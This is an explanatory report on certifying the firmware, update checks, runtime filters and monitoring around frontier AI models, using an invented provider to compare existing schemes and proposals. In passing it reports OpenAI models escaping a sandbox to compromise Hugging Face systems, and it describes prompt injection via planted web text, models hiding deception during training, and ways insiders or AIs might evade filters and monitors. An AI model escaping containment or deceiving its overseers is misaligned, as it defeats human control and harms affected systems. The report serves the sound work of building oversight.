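# Security certification of the control systems around frontier AI models

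## What are an AI provider's control systems, and what would certifying them mean?

A frontier AI provider is a company that develops and runs AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. These companies use four kinds of control systems around their models. Firmware is low-level software built into chips, servers and network devices to start and manage them. Update validation is the set of checks that a change to a model, prompt, filter or other component must pass before it goes live. Runtime safeguards block or limit requests, outputs or actions while the model is in use. Runtime monitoring records and examines that use so that staff can notice and handle problems.

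Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a defined system meets a defined standard, usually for a limited time. Governments have recognised one another's security certificates since 2000 for IT products ranging from smartcards to office printers. No known scheme certifies all four kinds of control system together at a frontier AI provider. Existing schemes cover only parts of these systems, and certification of the rest is still only proposed.

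### One request through a provider

Larkfield is an invented provider that sells access to its model over the internet. An employee of one of its customers asks the model to look up a supplier's new prices on the supplier's website and enter them in a spreadsheet.

Larkfield's gateway first checks who sent the request, whether the account is within its limits, and whether it may use the requested features. An input filter, typically a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, then blocks the request or lets it through. Other software adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, and sends both to a server where the model runs on accelerator chips, which are processors built for AI calculations. All the software on that server depends on firmware that ran before the operating system started.

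An output filter examines the model's answer before the customer sees it. In this case the model also asks to open a web page, so a permission system checks the address against Larkfield's allow-list and refuses any address that isn't on it. (A block-list does the opposite and permits any address that isn't on it.) The text of the page then goes back to the model, and a stranger may have planted instructions in it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, points out that the developer's instructions, the user's words and outside text all reach the model as one sequence, and nothing enforces the difference between them. The permission system therefore has to work even when a web page has misled the model.

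The gateway, the filters and the permission system write logs. An automated monitor reads these logs and passes suspicious cases to a human reviewer.

The 2026 study *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes Larkfield, a fictional but generic frontier AI company based on published model documentation, risk reports and talks by employees. In the study's baseline, no one can access the most sensitive assets alone, and allow-lists determine which programs may run. Monitoring has three stages: a highly capable model as monitor, then filtering and summarising, then a limited human audit.

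| Control system | Where it sits at Larkfield | What fails if someone compromises it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Beneath every server, accelerator and network device that handles the request | The machine can run altered software while its status reports look normal, so filters and logs on it lose their value |
| Update validation | Beside the request's path, in the process by which staff change the model, prompts, filters, lists and firmware | One bad change reaches every customer, and it may disable any other control |
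| Runtime safeguards | On the path: account check, input and output filters, tool permissions | Harmful requests, answers or actions get through, possibly for a single account |
| Runtime monitoring | Alongside and after the path: logs, automated monitor, human review | Failures elsewhere continue unnoticed, and investigators later lack records |

Some of these failures have already happened. Update validation failed at Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*. The company had a review process for such changes, but someone had bypassed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. Tool permissions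 failed in a later incident, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then agreed to a review by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

Unlike the other three, monitoring stops nothing by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes it as a means of detection and escalation, whose value depends on whether a signal leads to a timely response such as human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version. An assessor would therefore need to examine how Larkfield's staff respond to alerts, including overnight, as well as the quality of the alerts.

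Customers can check very little of this themselves. They see only what the interface returns, and Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation. Even if Larkfield is honest, it may be mistaken about its own systems, and customers can't check that either. Checking for either problem requires an inspection from inside the provider.

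Most of the technology a certifier would examine already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in production at a major commercial provider. The rating measures availability, not resistance to attack, and no mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

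### How the Common Criteria turn a promise into a certificate

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT hardware, firmware and software. They are the most useful model for Larkfield because they require a company to write down exactly what it claims. The 2022 text is free to download from the participating governments' portal. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a newer edition of the standard's first part in May 2026.

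An evaluation starts by defining what the assessor will examine, called the target of evaluation. The target may be a product, part of a product or several products together. Larkfield might choose its output filter and the software staff use to change it, and leave out the model. The standard permits this as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

A protection profile sets out security requirements for a class of product, such as network firewalls. Users, vendors and government experts can write one together so that buyers can compare products. A profile relevant to Larkfield might cover "output filters of hosted AI models". The security target is the company's own document about its product. It names the assets to protect, the threats to them and the controls that counter those threats. It may also claim to meet a protection profile, but this is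 optional. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a list from a testing company, includes a 2026 entry for an OpenText login product with no profile.

The security target also divides the controls into two groups. The evaluator determines whether the controls inside the target of evaluation work correctly. The evaluator does not test controls in the operational environment (the building, the network, the people), and instead accepts as true the assumptions that the security target lists about them.

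The company then hires a laboratory. The Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* page describes Canada's national programme, in which the laboratory must be accredited, meaning that a higher body has recognised it as competent and impartial. Its evaluators first examine the security target to see whether the controls would counter the threats if they worked. They then examine the product to see whether the controls do work. A national certification body oversees the technical work and publishes the result. The Common Criteria portal lists the countries that accept one another's certificates under a recognition arrangement. According to the Cyber Centre, a certificate is neither an endorsement of the product nor a warranty.

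The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checks a claim. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels. Each level adds documents that the company must hand over, and from the second level on, the evaluators must show that the product resists an attacker of a stated strength, measured by factors such as expertise, resources and time.

| Level | What the evaluators work from | Attacker the product must resist |
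|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold and its manuals; the developer need not help | None specified; a search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Also a basic design description and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Also fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a complete interface description and the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
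| EAL5 | Also semi-formal design descriptions and a more analysable structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Also the most demanding design evidence and independent testing on the scale | High |

A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means more checking of the same claim, and even EAL7 does not broaden what is claimed. EAL4 is probably the highest level to which an existing product line can be adapted economically. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, says international recognition is generally limited to EAL2, with a separate route for certificates based on jointly developed protection profiles. A proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels applies graded levels to AI companies.

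Larkfield would strain this certification process in two places. A certificate covers only a particular version in a particular configuration. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre warned of a critical flaw in certified Cisco routers and advised users to install a newer version, which it said was not certified. Owners had to choose between keeping the certified version and fixing the flaw. An AI provider that changes its filters every week would face the same choice with each change.

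The other difficulty is that certifying the four components separately does not certify the system they form. The Common Criteria provide techniques for combining evaluations when one component sits on top of another and leaves it unchanged, as a smartcard's software sits on its chip. A filter on top of certified firmware fits that pattern reasonably well. The standard also describes components that exchange data in both directions, and components embedded in a larger product where each can interfere with the rest, but it offers no specific constructs for evaluating those combinations. Much of Larkfield looks like the latter two, since its monitor reads the filter's logs and can trigger a change to the filter, and its update process can rewrite both.

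### "No single employee can switch off the output filter"

Suppose Larkfield makes this promise to its customers. No laboratory could test it as worded. An employee could get around the filter without stopping the program, by raising the score at which it blocks an answer, routing traffic around it, adding an account to an exemption list or reinstalling an old version. "Single employee" has to include administrators and people who control an automated process that can approve changes. "Cannot" means little unless Larkfield specifies how skilled the employee is and how long they have.

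A suitable claim for a security target might be that, in the live service, no change that stops, bypasses or weakens the output filter takes effect until two authorised people have approved it with separate hardware keys.

Under the Common Criteria, evaluators typically assume that administrators follow the rules. One of the standard's examples of an objective for the environment is that administrative staff do not behave maliciously. A customer can support this objective with penalties in employment contracts, but the evaluator does not check whether it is met. If Larkfield's security target included this objective, the filter could be certified even though one administrator could turn it off. To prevent this, the security target has to list the lone insider as a threat and include the approval software in the target of evaluation.

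For the test, Larkfield gives the assessors an engineer's account and then an administrator's, on a copy of the live system. They try every route they can find, including lowering the filter's sensitivity, redirecting traffic, approving their own change through a second account, logging in to the server directly, resetting a colleague's key and invoking the emergency procedure for outages. After each attempt, they send a fixed set of prompts whose answers the filter should block. The claim holds if no change takes effect without a second person's approval and the filter blocks exactly what it blocked before. Since a copy can differ from the original, the assessors also compare cryptographic fingerprints of its software and settings with those of the live system.

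Besides the test results, the assessors need the list of everyone with rights over the filter, the code and settings of the approval system, every recorded change to the filter with its approvals, and every use of the emergency procedure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists comparable material for the permissions of AI agents: sandbox criteria, records of which tools and websites internal agents can reach, and the policy engines that allow or block their actions in real time. It also says that companies may hesitate to share such files, even with assessors on their premises, because the files would help an intruder.

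### Existence, design and operation

A control may be badly designed, or people may ignore it even if it is designed well. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rules US federal agencies follow for their controls, therefore treats designing, implementing and operating a control as separate tasks. An assessor can check each one separately.

Looking at the setting on a given day shows whether Larkfield's two-person rule exists. Whether it is well designed depends on whether one person could still disable the filter if everyone and everything followed the rule as written. The attack on the copy is mostly enough to establish that. Only records from a given period can show whether the rule worked during that period. Under an earlier version of the rules of PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, testing a control's operation meant checking that it operated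 as designed and that the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so effectively. A second approver who clicks "yes" on changes they cannot read would fail the second check.

Cloud companies already buy similar reports. In a SOC 2 report, an American format for service companies, an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. In an example of Type 2 testing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor checks that the company revoked access for a sample of former employees.

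Sampling suits controls for which an occasional lapse is tolerable, but it is poorly suited to Larkfield's claim, which promises that something never happens. If staff changed the filter 300 times in six months and one change slipped past the second approver, a random sample of 25 changes would have about an 8% chance (25 in 300) of catching it. The assessor should instead have a program compare all 300 changes with their approvals, and should take the list of changes from the servers, because the approval system has no record of a change that bypassed it.

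xAI's review process for prompts would have passed a check for existence. The company's account leaves open exactly how the change got past review, but it responded by promising additional checks on what its employees could do to the prompt, which suggests a gap in the design.

How much an assessor can know depends on when the assessment happens. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, groups security controls into fifteen families across design, development, deployment and operation. Access control, logging and change management run through all four stages. Runtime monitoring is the only family that first appears at deployment. Before a release, an assessor can therefore examine the monitoring plan and try it on test traffic, but has no operating history to examine.

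### What a certificate would and would not cover

Evaluation, certification and audit have related but distinct meanings. In the Common Criteria, an evaluation is an assessment against defined criteria, and certification is a further step in which another body may inspect the evaluators' results and issue a certificate. AI researchers use "evaluation" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a narrower activity, a systematic, evidence-based examination against stated criteria. The paper reserves "frontier AI audit" for work by outsiders who have deep access to non-public information, assess a company against standards and verify its safety and security claims. An audit can end with a list of faults and no certificate.

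An attestation report, such as SOC 2, gives a professional's opinion to people who intend to rely on it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's statement about its own controls, the accountant's opinion and, if the work covered how the controls operated, the tests and their results. Hardware attestation is unrelated. It is a signed report from a machine that shows which firmware and software it is running. Accreditation concerns the assessor, as with the Canadian laboratories, but the Common Criteria also use the word for official permission to operate a system in its full setting, including people and buildings.

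Certifying the control systems does not certify that the model is safe. Larkfield's filter could satisfy the two-person claim and still miss a fifth of the dangerous answers that reach it, because that claim covers only who can change the filter. A second certificate could cover how well the filter recognises danger, for stated kinds of content and a stated strength of attacker. Even then, the model behind the filter might help with a crime if asked, or pursue aims of its own when given tools. The controls may contain such a model for a while, but they do not make it safe, and an assessor who has examined only the controls has no grounds for an opinion on the model.

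Company-level certificates are even further removed from the control systems themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, responsibilities and risk processes. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that a company can meet these requirements and still deploy a system that performs badly. The alternative is an independent opinion on specific technical claims under existing rules for assurance work. Brown runs an AI audit firm and so has a stake in that alternative, but meeting the standard still doesn't show that a company's systems perform well.

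Brown's more telling evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The auditors could handle questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they found almost no agreed criteria for judging how the algorithms themselves behaved, so each audit firm had to write its own from the text of the law. Assessors at Larkfield would likewise know how to plan the work, gather evidence and write an opinion, but they would first need a standard for judging the filter.

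## Which standards and proposals exist, and what does each cover?

Larkfield could obtain at least six kinds of certificate or assurance report today. Two are based on ISO standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls, is the usual American counterpart. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists control objectives in 18 domains. HITRUST, a certification organisation with roots in health care, sells an AI security certification as an add-on to its general ones. AIUC-1, a standard from 2025, covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as opening web pages or changing files.

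Two other schemes are still proposals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for protecting AI models from attacks by the most capable states, a goal known as Security Level 5. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves.

In the table below, "covered" means a requirement deals directly with that kind of control. "Partly" means a general requirement applies to it, or a requirement deals with only some of it. These labels don't indicate how well the scheme tests the control.

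| Scheme | Firmware | Update validation | Runtime safeguards | Monitoring | Who issues the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent; A.4.5 asks only for a record of computing resources | Partly: A.6.2.6, updates in operation | Partly: 6.1.3, if the company's own risk treatment selects them | Covered: A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8, monitoring and event logs | Accredited certification body | In use |
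| ISO/IEC 27001 | Partly: A.8.9, hardware configuration | Covered: A.8.32, change management | Partly: A.5.15, access control | Partly: A.8.15 and A.8.16, security events | Accredited certification body | In use |
| SOC 2 | Partly: CC8.1, changes to infrastructure | Covered: CC8.1, testing and approval of changes | Partly: CC6.1, access control | Partly: CC7.2, signs of attack or malfunction | Accounting firm | In use; revision open for comment |
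| AIUC-1 | Absent | Partly: review of configuration, quarterly retests | Covered: Security domain, including prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions | Partly: review of logs | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | In use |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Partly, through SOC 2 | Covered, through SOC 2 | Covered, through AIUC-1 | Partly, through both | As for its two parts | Announced October 2026 |
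| AI Controls Matrix | Partly: Infrastructure Security domain | Covered: Change Control and Configuration Management domain | Covered: Application and Interface Security domain | Covered: Logging and Monitoring domain | The company itself or an outside assessor | In use |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Partly, through the general assessment it is added to | Partly, through the same assessment | Covered: filtering of AI inputs and outputs | Covered: AI system logging and monitoring | HITRUST, from an outside assessor's work | In use |
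| Security Level 5 draft | Covered: section 1.2 and control SI-7(15) | Covered for code: section 1.2, testing and signing | Partly: section 1.2, screening of incoming data | Partly: section 1.2, monitoring of staff | For buildings, the company's own security officer | Draft 0.1 |
| AI Assurance Levels | Partly: hardware checks at AAL-4 only | Partly: release records from AAL-2 | Covered: tests with filters on and off from AAL-1 | Partly: escalation logs from AAL-2 | Private auditors | Proposed; some audits resemble AAL-1 |

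Firmware has the weakest coverage. The schemes in use cover it, if at all, only through general rules about hardware or infrastructure, and an assessor could satisfy those rules without looking at the code that starts an accelerator chip.

Update validation looks much better because software companies had to control changes long before they ran AI models. But whether Larkfield's auditor would see a change to the system prompt depends on where Larkfield keeps the prompt. If staff edit it in a settings panel and the auditor samples changes from the code repository, the sample won't include the edit, and an incident like the one at xAI could happen at a company with a clean report.

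No scheme in use or known proposal would put all four control systems under one certificate. Together, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 nominally cover all four, but they cover firmware and monitoring only partly, and the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate may describe different parts of the company. The higher AI Assurance Levels come closest in intended coverage, since AAL-3 presumes that every company activity is in scope. However, they describe how thoroughly auditors should investigate and set no requirements for a filter or an update process.

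Zhou and colleagues mapped seven groups of frameworks and regulations clause by clause onto security goals, and found a gap that the four columns don't show: none covers "service integrity" from the customer's side. Under their definition, the answers a customer receives must differ from those of the contracted model by no more than a set tolerance, and the bill must match the published price for what the customer used. Larkfield could hold every certificate in the table and still, on busy days, serve a cheaper model than the one it sold.

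### What the ISO certificates and SOC 2 examine

Each of the two ISO standards covers how a company manages one kind of risk, and accredited certification bodies issue the certificates. AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), for example, announced that the firm may now certify organisations that set up an AI management system.

The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and compares those controls with the list in the standard's Annex A. It records in a statement of applicability which of the listed controls it uses and why it left out the others. The certification body checks that this process is sound and that the chosen controls are in place.

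A clause number in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A.8.32 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires procedures for managing changes to information systems, but Larkfield's certificate does not cover changes to its filter if the filter is outside the certified scope. A customer who wants to rely on the certificate also needs the scope and the statement of applicability.

ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the subject, but it lets the company decide the technical content. Under its control A.6.2.6, an organisation defines what an AI system needs for continued operation, including monitoring, repairs and updates. It does not specify how many dangerous requests a monitor must catch or how soon a person must look at an alert.

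SOC 2 criteria state a result, and each company chooses how to achieve it. Criterion CC8.1, for example, is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Larkfield would write its own controls to meet this criterion, and the accountant would test them. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have very different controls. A Type 2 report is more useful than an ISO certificate in one respect, because it describes the controls, the tests and the results. A knowledgeable customer can see from it whether anyone tested the two-person rule for the output filter.

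The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is taking comments on a revised draft of the criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). For a provider like Larkfield, a useful revision would list prompts, filter settings and model versions among the changes that need approval. The existing text is broad enough to include them but doesn't name them, so a company and its accountant can overlook them.

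The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and HITRUST's certification both mention AI inputs and outputs. The matrix is mainly a catalogue of controls, and a company can assess itself against it, so a registry entry may be based on the company's own answers. HITRUST requires an outside assessor and reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. Both were written mainly for ordinary businesses that build or use AI, but a frontier provider faces much more serious threats from attackers and insiders.

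### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 tests how an AI product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which text from a stranger misleads the model. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs these audits, AIUC-1 examines individual agents, while ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation.

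For certification, an outside audit firm reviews the product's code, configuration and logs in live use. AIUC separately attacks the agent with adversarial prompts, then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first authorised audit firm, describes the same division of work. The Cloud Security Alliance lists two checks after certification, which are quarterly red teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

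Companies are already using the scheme. KPMG (2026) obtained a certificate for its own AI platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests, including tests of prompt injection and high-risk subjects. Sensiba's first audit was of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Neither company is a frontier provider certifying the systems around its own models. Larkfield could put its web-browsing agent through the same tests, and the result would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about who can replace the filter or what firmware runs beneath it.

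Critics object that one company, AIUC, leads the writing of the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. A certifier earns more if more products pass, and an insurer that certifies its own customers can make its policies easier to sell. *What to Make of AIUC-1* describes this conflict of interest and the founders' reply, which is that AIUC has a reason to test strictly because it pays if certified agents fail.

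The reply is good when AIUC insures the agent and the policy covers the loss. It is weaker when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, when the damage exceeds the policy's maximum, or when the damage falls on someone with no claim under the policy. It is also weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, because the certifier then keeps the fee and passes on much of the cost of a mistake. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many certified agents it insures, up to what amount, and how many applicants fail.

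Outside audit firms reduce the conflict only somewhat, because AIUC also accredits them. Sensiba became a full assessor after AIUC watched it perform an audit. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, Schellman had to satisfy ANAB, an American accreditation body that does not issue the certificates itself. A consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders contributes to AIUC-1, which brings in buyers' views, but AIUC still decides whether to issue each certificate.

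In October 2026 the accountants' institute, the AICPA, joined the scheme. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a combined assurance for AI agents, and Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Judging by the table's first column, "comprehensive" overstates what it covers for a model provider. The combination still makes sense, because a SOC 2 audit checks whether people operated the controls over a period, while AIUC-1 testing tries to break the product those controls are supposed to protect.

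### A standard for defence against states

The Security Level 5 draft assumes a much stronger attacker, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and state support. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It lists what a company that already follows the catalogue must add or change. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, must be kept in isolated enclaves that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Critical operations require two people. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a thief who had defeated every other control, and the chips must have a built-in way to prove their identity and software.

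These are the strictest rules in the table for the machines and changes to them, but they do not cover the service in which Larkfield answered the request about a supplier's prices. The Security Level 5 network has no outside connections and serves development, training and internal use of models. Its screening targets incoming data, and Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of malicious content an open research problem. They also leave to later versions measures specific to a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

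The draft adapts American government rules for secure buildings. Another weakness as a basis for certification is that it names the company's chief security officer or site security manager as the accrediting authority. An outside certifier could use the same requirements, but would first have to turn them into tests that don't depend on that person's assurance.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

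The main worry behind the AALs is what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and readers draw a conclusion about the whole. Larkfield might guard its public interface well but store its model's weights carelessly. A favourable report on the interface's filter would then be true, but a thief who took the weights could run the model without the filter.

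Each level adds to the access of the level before it. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they cannot detect | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through its interface, with filters on or off; selected internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
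| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
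| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; internal safety communications; any system or decision the auditors choose | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

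At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, do some red teaming, read documents and interview key staff. To check Larkfield's promise about its output filter, they would read the two-person rule and largely accept Larkfield's written statement that people follow it.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They also read release checklists and escalation logs. For the filter, they could compare a sample of changes with the approvals and ask engineers in private what happens when something breaks overnight.

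AAL-3 auditors stay with a company for years and review its major decisions as it makes them. Software monitors the models and their settings for changes, and a material change automatically invalidates the certificate. A forged approval might still deceive the auditors if the forger also controlled the monitoring software.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that Larkfield may be trying to cheat. They therefore attack the verification tools themselves, use hardware attestation, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Several teams with no shared dependencies work in parallel, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because governments might need it to check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI.

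Buyers could be misled if they read AALs like the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels (EALs). A higher EAL means deeper checking of the same claim, whereas a higher AAL means deeper checking of a wider subject, moving from one system towards the entire company. A customer therefore could not tell from an AAL-2 rating how thoroughly anyone had attacked the output filter. To certify the filter, an assessor would still need a security target and a stated strength of attacker.

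The paper recommends AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. AIUC is among AVERI's funders, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC. These ties are no reason to reject the scale, but the people who design AI assurance and those who would sell it are still a small, overlapping group.

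### Which of the forecasts have come true?

The forecast for AAL-1 was unlikely to be wrong, since it described what evaluators already did. The forecast date for AAL-2, early to mid-2026, has now arrived. The components of AAL-2 have appeared, but in separate projects.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part between mid-February and mid-March 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review, informed by non-public material, of the section of Anthropic's risk report on AI that automates research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two visits to company premises. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second, an investigation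 at OpenAI, lasted six days, and the evaluators could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

These projects went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, with access to staff, internal systems and confidential documents. None fully matches the description of AAL-2, which calls for months of work across a company's systems and practices, including interviews in several departments and reproduction of the company's own tests. The forecast was about readiness, so the absence of a complete audit does not refute it, but so far it has been confirmed only for individual methods.

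The paper made that forecast conditional on better ways to protect trade secrets, and there has been progress on these. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the method. Both sides approved the code in advance, each sent its encrypted secrets to a protected area of a Google server, and hardware attestation showed which software was running there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

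Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model, though the model was the cheapest and fastest of its family and fitted on one chip. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An AAL-4 auditor could not accept a report verified this way, because the company under suspicion would be vouching for itself. The pilot tested a model's answers, and nobody has yet shown that the technique works for examining a provider's update process or its monitoring, where the secrets are spread over many systems and people.

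AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet due. Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, which is a step towards AAL-3. But a full AAL-3 audit looks unlikely by early 2027. That is only weeks away, and the audit requires continuous monitoring, payment from someone other than the company, and the right to examine any system or decision.

### Approval regulation and its rivals

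All the schemes described so far produce information, and a company that fails one can usually go on selling its product. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees that tests have shown it to be safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

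Any company planning a training run above a set amount of computation must first apply for a training authorisation. In the application, the company describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, the regulator monitors the run and works with the company to draw up a certification basis, a list of requirements for lawful release. The company also plans an experiment to test each requirement. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the requirements. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may offer the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

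Approval regulation has no row in the table because the licence is for the model. It could still apply to Larkfield's control systems through the deployment card. A regulator might allow release only with a named output filter, a two-person rule for changing it, and a monitor that meets a stated detection rate. Breaking the two-person rule would then breach the licence.

*Certified Safe* supports its case by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which it puts at two deaths since 2010 on more than ten million flights a year. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI regulation, because aircraft engineers have had decades to learn which tests predict a crash. The report itself lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles. The others are companies using unapproved models internally, a computation threshold that may cover safe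 models, and the burden on innovation.

Its historical example shows why the choice of test matters. In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold.

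Several later proposals keep the outside examination but drop the regulator's veto. In the version promoted by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, government sets standards for outcomes and licenses private "independent verification organisations". Certified developers gain partial protection from liability, but participation is voluntary, whereas *Certified Safe* makes certification a condition of doing business. California adopted part of this idea in September 2026 with a law setting standards for such organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

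In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that a market of verifiers would fail, and points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, a bank could go to another. The agencies had government recognition too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years late and never threatened their survival. The same reasoning is also relevant to AIUC, whose founders rely on the prospect of insurance losses to encourage careful decisions now. Fathom's scheme does let the government withdraw a verifier's licence, so its strength depends on whether officials would notice lax work and act before a disaster exposed it.

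Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, proposes outside scrutiny during training, as *Certified Safe* does, but the developer would not need permission to proceed. According to MINT Lab, the assessors would test intermediate versions of a model, then examine the training data, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that a model may behave deceptively midway through training and hide it by the end, so testing only the finished model would miss it. The assessment runs alongside training and never delays a release, which makes it easier for developers to accept, but they remain free to release the model whatever the assessors find.

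## How would the firmware beneath a model be certified?

No existing certificate covers all the firmware in an AI server. To certify Larkfield's firmware, an assessor would have to find out which version runs on each machine and whether that version is secure. Machines can supply signed evidence of the version, but experts have to read the code and attack the hardware to judge whether it is secure.

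### The devices below the operating system

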